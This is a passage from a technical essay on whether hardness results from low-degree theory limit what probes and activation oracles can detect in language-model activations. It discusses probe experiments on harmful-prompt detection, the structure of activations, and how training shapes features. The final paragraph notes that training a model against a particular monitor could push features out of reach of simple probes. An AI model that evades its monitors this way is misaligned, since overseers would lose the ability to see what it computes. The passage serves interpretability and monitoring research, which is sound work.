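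These failures do not mean that the information was hidden. In one version of the arithmetic test, the oracle received middle-layer activations for the whole prompt. The upper half of the model computes its answer from those same activations, so at least one network can extract the answer from them. The oracle's training had not taught it to do so. For sycophancy, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an online account of the same experiments, reports that a probe trained on the same activations reached an AUROC of 0.77. That comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers scored the probe on its own training data.

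The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When asked why the model had abandoned a line of reasoning, the oracle picked the right answer from four options 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model given only the same words. With only 15 questions, that difference is about three answers. In another test, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason. The oracle's answer changed to match in 8 of 15 cases, and each time it repeated a word that came just before the activations it received.

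An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, oracles gave comparable or better answers without activations than with them. The 2026 study recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that the oracle cannot solve from nearby text. With these controls, a success would be evidence about the activations, but a failure would still be poor evidence that a feature is hidden, even from a linear probe.

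### Telling a degree limit from other failures

A linear probe may score badly because the feature needs a higher degree, but also because there are too few labels, the new texts differ from the training texts, or the labels are wrong. Different experiments isolate these causes:

| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Degree too low | Raise the degree while keeping the texts and labels the same, with far more labels than parameters |
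| Too few labels | Train the same kind of probe on more labels |
| Shifted inputs | Test the same probe on new texts from the training source and from elsewhere |
| Wrong labels | Relabel the texts on which the probe and the label disagree |

The clearest sign of a degree limit is that a probe cannot fit even its training data, as happened in the circular-parity test. More labels cannot help in that case. For a linear probe on a real layer, this sign is useful only when the labelled texts greatly outnumber the dimensions, because with fewer texts the probe can fit almost any labels.

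Lee and Kondor measured how having few labels affects linear probes for toxicity and sentiment in two models. Increasing the labels from 25 to 500 raised the AUROC by 13 to 23 points, far more than raising the probe's degree did on harmful prompts. They also showed that good linear probes existed even when 25 labels were too few to find them. They transferred a toxicity probe from Qwen-2.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-3B, using unlabelled texts to match the two models' activations. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 without any labels from the second model, while a new probe trained on 25 labels reached only 0.705.

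In the WildGuardMix experiment, the largest drop in F1 was from the validation prompts, which Oldfield and colleagues had set aside from the training data, to the separate test set. Average F1 fell from 96.5 to 85.9 for the linear probes and from 97.8 to 86.7 for the degree-5 probes. The degree-5 probes closed 37% of the gap between the linear probes' F1 and a perfect score on the validation prompts, but only 6% on the test prompts. Most of the test errors therefore have some cause other than degree, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether the prompts or the labels changed.

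Oldfield and colleagues also tested the Gemma probes on other datasets without retraining them. On ToxicChat, F1 was 46 for the linear probe, 53 for a neural network and 58 for the degree-5 probe. The degree-5 probe detected more of the toxic prompts than the linear one (82% against 79%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the non-toxic prompts (8% against 13%), so a different threshold alone does not explain its advantage. Higher degree may help more on unfamiliar texts than on familiar ones, but this is a single comparison on one model.

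All three probes had low precision on ToxicChat, which Oldfield and colleagues attribute mainly to the dataset's labels. For example, ToxicChat labels "Show me some bikini wallpapers" as harmless, but the degree-5 probe and the neural network flagged it. All three probes caught at least 99% of 200 plainly harmful prompts from another dataset, HarmBench. The probes had learned WildGuardMix's standard of harm, and increasing the degree would not make them match a different standard.

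A probe can perform worse on shifted inputs even when the labels are right. Lee and Kondor trained a linear classifier on word counts alone, and its AUROC for toxicity was 0.90. On test texts where the toxic and harmless examples had similar vocabulary, it fell to 0.71, while the transferred activation probe fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Both classifiers are linear in their inputs, so the difference comes from what the inputs contain. For jailbreaking, they removed every test prompt that contained one of the 50 most predictive words, which left no jailbreaks.

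## How the theory's assumptions compare with a trained network

None of these experiments tests a prediction of low-degree theory. As of December 2026, no published work appears to compute a low-degree advantage for the activations of a trained language model. The closest is *EigenTrack* (2025), which detects hallucinations by tracking the eigenvalues of a model's activations over a sliding window of tokens. Its null distribution is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of a table of independent random numbers. *EigenTrack* treats eigenvalues that stand out from this law as real structure. A direction of extra variance produces such an eigenvalue at the same threshold where low-degree polynomials start to detect it, but *EigenTrack* does not use the low-degree method.

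### Independent entries

*EigenTrack* justifies its null distribution by arguing that normalisation and training leave an activation's coordinates only weakly correlated, but direct measurements suggest otherwise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counts how many principal components are needed to explain a given share of the variance in a layer. If the coordinates were independent and had equal variance, half of the variance would take half of the components, or 2,048 at a width of 4,096, and 90% would take about 3,700.

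| Model | Width | Middle layer, 50% | Middle layer, 90% | Last layer, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 | 611 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 452 |

The first token's large activation explains the layers with a single dominant component. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that this activation grows to thousands of times its earlier length in the middle layers. If 999 tokens have activations of length 1 and the first has length 1,000, a single direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length. In Llama-3-8B, removing the feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token stopped the activations from collapsing onto one direction. Leaving that token out of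 the dataset should have much the same effect on an analysis.

Outliers are not the whole story, though. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) rescaled every activation to length 1, and 30 components still explained 40–90% of the variance in six models with widths of around 5,000. (That analysis pooled all layers, so some of the variance comes from differences between layers.)

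The theory can handle correlated activations if the covariance matrix is known. Multiplying each activation vector by the inverse square root of the matrix makes the coordinates uncorrelated and, for Gaussian data, independent. This change of coordinates is linear, so every polynomial keeps the same degree. But if a researcher estimates the matrix from the same activations, every direction ends up with a variance of exactly 1, including any direction that the researcher hoped to detect by its extra variance. The estimate has to come from other texts, and the result then depends on the choice of texts.

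When activations are labeled, shuffling the labels gives a natural null distribution, because it keeps all the correlations among the activations but breaks their connection to the feature. A researcher can run any probe on shuffled labels to see how well it does by chance. A lower bound for all low-degree polynomials is harder to get, because the usual calculation needs a list of polynomials that are uncorrelated under Q, and these are easy to write down only when the entries are independent. *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing* (2026) avoids this problem by expanding in the independent variables that generate the data, but nobody knows what those variables are for activations.

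The distributions of individual coordinates are weaker evidence for the theory's assumptions than they seem. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that hidden states are roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers, but data can look Gaussian in every coordinate and still be far from Gaussian in other directions. Suppose we code 4,096 coin flips as 1 and −1 and rotate the resulting vector at random. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of thousands of flips and looks almost perfectly Gaussian, but the data still take only two values along 4,096 directions.

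### Features and the dominant directions

A linear probe can still work when a few directions dominate, because it can give them small weights. Li and Subramani trained linear probes for inflection (such as plural or past tense) on 19 models of English, and average accuracy stayed around 90–100% at all depths.

Methods that don't use labels are affected more. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions of largest variance first. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction of a linear probe for truth accounted for an average of 7.5% of the variance at one layer across nine tasks, while the direction with the most variance at right angles to it accounted for 26.9%. In five of the tasks, the truth direction accounted for about 1% or less. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar result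 for the direction that determines the next token. Even at the final layer, the average angle between that direction and the main directions of variance was between 73 and 82 degrees.

This affects the sample sizes in the earlier sections, which used the full width for d. In Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer, 240 components hold half of the variance. If a feature with generative exponent 4 lay entirely within them, an efficient search restricted to those components would need on the order of 240², or 58,000, labelled activations instead of 17 million. The restriction would not help find a feature outside those components.

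### Symmetry

Hidden neurons are interchangeable before training. Relabelling them does not change what the network computes or, with standard random starting weights and optimisers, how likely training is to produce a given network. Over many training runs, a feature is therefore equally likely to end up in any set of neurons of a given size, which is the kind of symmetry that low-degree theory assumes.

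Most of the sample sizes in earlier sections assume a stronger symmetry, under which every direction is equally likely. Real layers do not have this symmetry. Li and Subramani found coordinates that reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B are around 30–40. If all directions were equally likely, such extreme values would almost never fall on a single coordinate.

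Wein suggests that if an idealised version of a problem is hard, the real problem is presumably even harder. I would not rely on that inference for activations, because a real layer has regularities that the idealised version lacks, and an analyst who notices them can use them to narrow the search.

### What plays the part of noise

The theory also adds random noise to the planted data. In *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, Chen and Li (2026) explain that noise which replaces each entry with probability ε multiplies every degree-j term of the likelihood ratio by (1 − ε)^j, just as it weakened the correlation of large parities. The noise therefore removes the high-degree information that a low-degree calculation leaves out.

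For some problems, this rules out every test, including slow ones. Chen and Li proved such a result for a fixed graph planted in a sparse random graph, if the planted graph can be cut into small pieces that share few vertices. They also constructed planted graphs that cannot be cut this way, for which the advantage vanishes up to degree (log n)² but some test still succeeds after noise. No comparable theorem covers a table of activations.

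A trained network adds no such noise. Apart from rounding, it computes the same activation every time it processes the same text. Several things could partly take the place of noise:

- Rounding: bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes each number by up to about 0.4%. That defeats the LLL algorithm, but it flips no signs, so Gaussian elimination would still work on bits stored as signs.
- Interference: to a probe for one feature, the other active features look like random noise. But they depend on the text, so someone who knows their directions and values can subtract them.
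- Label errors: human annotators make mistakes, though often systematic ones. A program that labels texts may make none.

Exact relations among coordinates occur in practice. For example, standard layer normalisation, before its learned rescaling, makes the coordinates of each activation sum to zero and their squares sum to d. These two relations are harmless, but they show that networks do not automatically destroy exact structure.

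### A fixed width

Low-degree theorems describe what happens as the problem grows. A statement such as "no polynomial succeeds when N is much smaller than d²" refers to a sequence of problems, and a model with d = 4,096 gives only one of them. The advantage can be computed for particular values of d, N and D, as in the table for parities of four features, but the inference from degree to running time has no precise meaning at a single width.

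For d = 4,096, the natural logarithm of d is 8.3 and its square is 69, so a degree of 12 could count as a constant, as "slightly more than log d" or as a small multiple of log d. Counting terms doesn't resolve this ambiguity. 10,000 activations have 41 million entries in total, and a polynomial of degree 12 in those entries can have more than 10⁸² terms. An algorithm can evaluate such a polynomial only if the polynomial has special structure.

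Applying the asymptotic theory properly requires a sequence of ever wider networks and a rule for how the feature changes with width. The feature's exponent might stay the same, or the number of neurons that carry the feature might grow. Model families such as Pythia come in several widths, so researchers could measure how particular features change.

### One network or a random ensemble

The most serious mismatch is that low-degree theory averages over a random hidden object, such as the direction u, while a probe is trained on one network, in which u is fixed. Wein warns against treating the location of a planted clique as fixed, because an algorithm could then have the right answer written into it. Similarly, a program could store a direction in 4,096 dimensions in 8 kilobytes, at 16 bits per number, and print it very quickly. So if a good linear probe exists for a particular network,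 no theorem can show that every efficient program fails to produce it.

The result depends heavily on whether u is random or fixed. For the band feature, whose exponent is 4, the advantage was small with a random u because two independent draws of u have a cosine of only about 1/64. The efficient method needed about 12 million activations in that case. If u is fixed, both draws are the same and the cosine is 1. The sum of y·h₄(u·x) over 1,000 labelled activations, which has dataset degree 5, then already has a ratio of about 10.6.

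The theory still applies to search procedures that treat all directions alike. One example is logistic regression that starts from zero weights, because rotating all the activations rotates the weights it returns in the same way. When the activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, such a procedure succeeds equally often for every u, so a bound on its average performance over random directions also applies to the one direction in a given network. However, real activations do not meet this condition, because their variance differs between directions.

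Someone also has to find an answer before it can be hard-coded, and nobody has yet done so for a newly trained network. But analysts can study a published model for years and share what they find, and directions can carry over from one model to another. Lee and Kondor transferred a toxicity probe between two Qwen models without using any labels from the second, so the second model's direction was far from a fresh random draw.

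### Access to more than samples

The tests in low-degree theory take only a dataset as input. Someone analysing a network can also choose its inputs, read its weights, compute gradients and change activations while it runs.

Choosing inputs can remove the hardness. With d = 4,096 and k = 4, searching for a noisy parity from samples meant considering about 10¹³ candidate sets. If we can ask for the label of any activation, we can instead take one activation and flip its coordinates one at a time. The label changes exactly when the flipped coordinate belongs to the parity, so 4,097 queries are enough without noise. If each answer independently has a one in ten chance of being wrong, repeating each query a few dozen times is enough to correct the errors.

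Gradients can be even more informative. If an output depends on an activation x only through u·x, its gradient with respect to x is a multiple of u, so one backward pass gives the direction of u unless the gradient is zero at that point.

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proved a much more general result for functions of the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σ_n(v_n·x),

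where each v_i is a feature direction and each σ_i describes how the output responds to it. The number of features n may exceed d. Liu's algorithm chooses inputs x, receives slightly inaccurate values of f(x), and finds every direction whose response is not close to linear. It works because the Fourier transform of each term is zero except on the line through the origin along v_i. The algorithm divides up the space of frequencies, uses queries to estimate how much of the transform lies in each region, and searches further only where it finds some.

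The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, n and the other parameters, provided that no two directions nearly coincide and the responses are not too steep. But if an algorithm has only samples, the statistical query lower bounds for such functions are exponential in the smaller of d and n.

These methods need something to answer their queries, and a network can do that if the feature is part of what it computes. But if the label is a person's judgement of a text, nobody can label an artificial activation that doesn't correspond to any text. Liu's theorem also covers only functions close to a sum of this form. Full access does not always help either, as ARC's result about obfuscated circuits showed.

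### Features of the data and features the model uses

Activations also reflect patterns in the data that the network may never use. For example, a network might receive the day's temperature and the hours of daylight and process them separately. A probe could read the season from its activations, because the two inputs rise and fall together, even if no later step depends on the season. A method that uses only activations cannot distinguish this feature from one that the network uses.

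Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues also urge caution about what can be concluded from finding information in a network.

Li and Subramani offer a partial example. In layers where a few directions dominated, their probes stayed accurate, but adding a vector to change a word's inflection worked less well. However, they judged success by whether their own probe's output changed, so the experiment does not show whether the model itself used the feature.

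One reply is that a probe that reliably flags harmful requests is a useful monitor whether or not the model uses the same direction, though it may fail when the pattern in the data changes. Another is that weights alone are not enough either. They may show that a network separates two groups of inputs, but whether that is safe depends on what the groups are, and finding that out requires running the network on real texts. Methods that combine activations with gradients or with information from later layers are meant to address both concerns.

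The distinction affects how to interpret both detection algorithms and hardness bounds in low-degree theory. An algorithm that detects hidden structure in activations may have found only a pattern in the texts. A bound that rules out detection from activations gives little information about a feature that an analyst could find by tracing how the network produces its output.

### Why training might favour visible features

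There is also an argument that trained networks rarely contain features of the hard kinds. Gradient descent adjusts a network using averages over batches of examples, which are close to what a statistical query algorithm receives. If such algorithms cannot find a feature, gradient descent should not be able to train a network to compute it.

At the start of training, a neuron with random weights in d = 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of about 1/64 with the relevant direction u. For a label with information exponent k, the part of the gradient that points towards u is proportional to the (k − 1)-th power of that cosine. That part is 64 times smaller at k = 2 than at k = 1, and about 262,000 times smaller at k = 4. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021) showed in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* that when training uses each example once,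 learning takes about d^(k−1) examples for k of at least 3, or about 69 billion at k = 4.

A network learns a label much faster when the label includes simpler terms that it can learn first. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and let the label be x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The network first learns x₁, which correlates with the label on its own. Once a neuron depends strongly on x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives it a clear signal about x₂, and the last term then does the same for x₃. In *The Merged-Staircase Property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) called this structure a staircase and showed that it is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn a function of a few coordinates from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d.

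Their follow-up, *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), defines the leap of a function as the largest number of new coordinates the network has to learn at once when the terms are learned in the best order. They conjectured that the running time is about d to the power of the leap, or d² if the leap is less than 2. They proved a version of this for a modified form of gradient descent on some functions of Gaussian inputs.

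| Label | Leap | Conjectured running time at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 17 million |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 17 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 69 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 280 trillion |

Experiments with parities are consistent with this. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several standard kinds of network on parities of k coordinates, for small k. The loss stayed flat for a long time, while the weights on the relevant coordinates were already growing, and then fell suddenly. The number of steps before the fall grew roughly as a power of the input's length, with an exponent that depended on k. The networks can therefore learn small parities, but large ones would take too many steps.

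Language models also seem to learn some simple features early. Li and Subramani probed training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Inflection was already easy to read at the earliest checkpoints, and selectivity, which corrects for memorised words, levelled off after the first few.

### Limits of the argument from training

The argument concerns what a network can learn from its own training signal, which is very different from the labels a researcher gives a probe. Li and Subramani list 15 trillion tokens of training text for Llama 3.1 8B. The 69 billion examples needed for a feature with exponent 4 would be less than 0.5% of that, although only some tokens carry information about any one feature. A network could therefore learn features that would take far more than 100,000 labelled activations to find.

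Networks can also build features in stages. Suppose a network learns four features separately because each helps to predict text, and their parity becomes useful later. If the network has 100 such features to combine, there are only about 3.9 million possible sets of four. A researcher who has only labels for the parity and 4,096 raw coordinates has about 10¹³ sets to search. The parity was fairly easy for the network to learn, but it may be hard for the researcher to find at a layer where the network has not yet computed it.

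Gradient descent is also not exactly a statistical query algorithm, because it can use small batches and reuse examples. The multi-index problem mentioned earlier shows that it sometimes needs far fewer samples than statistical query bounds predict.

Finally, training can push a feature into a form that simple probes cannot read, as the penalty on linear probes did with the country feature in the second text classifier. The training used the country labels, and the penalty measured how well linear probes could read them, so gradient descent did not have to discover a hard feature from scratch. Training a model against a particular monitor would provide the same kind of signal.
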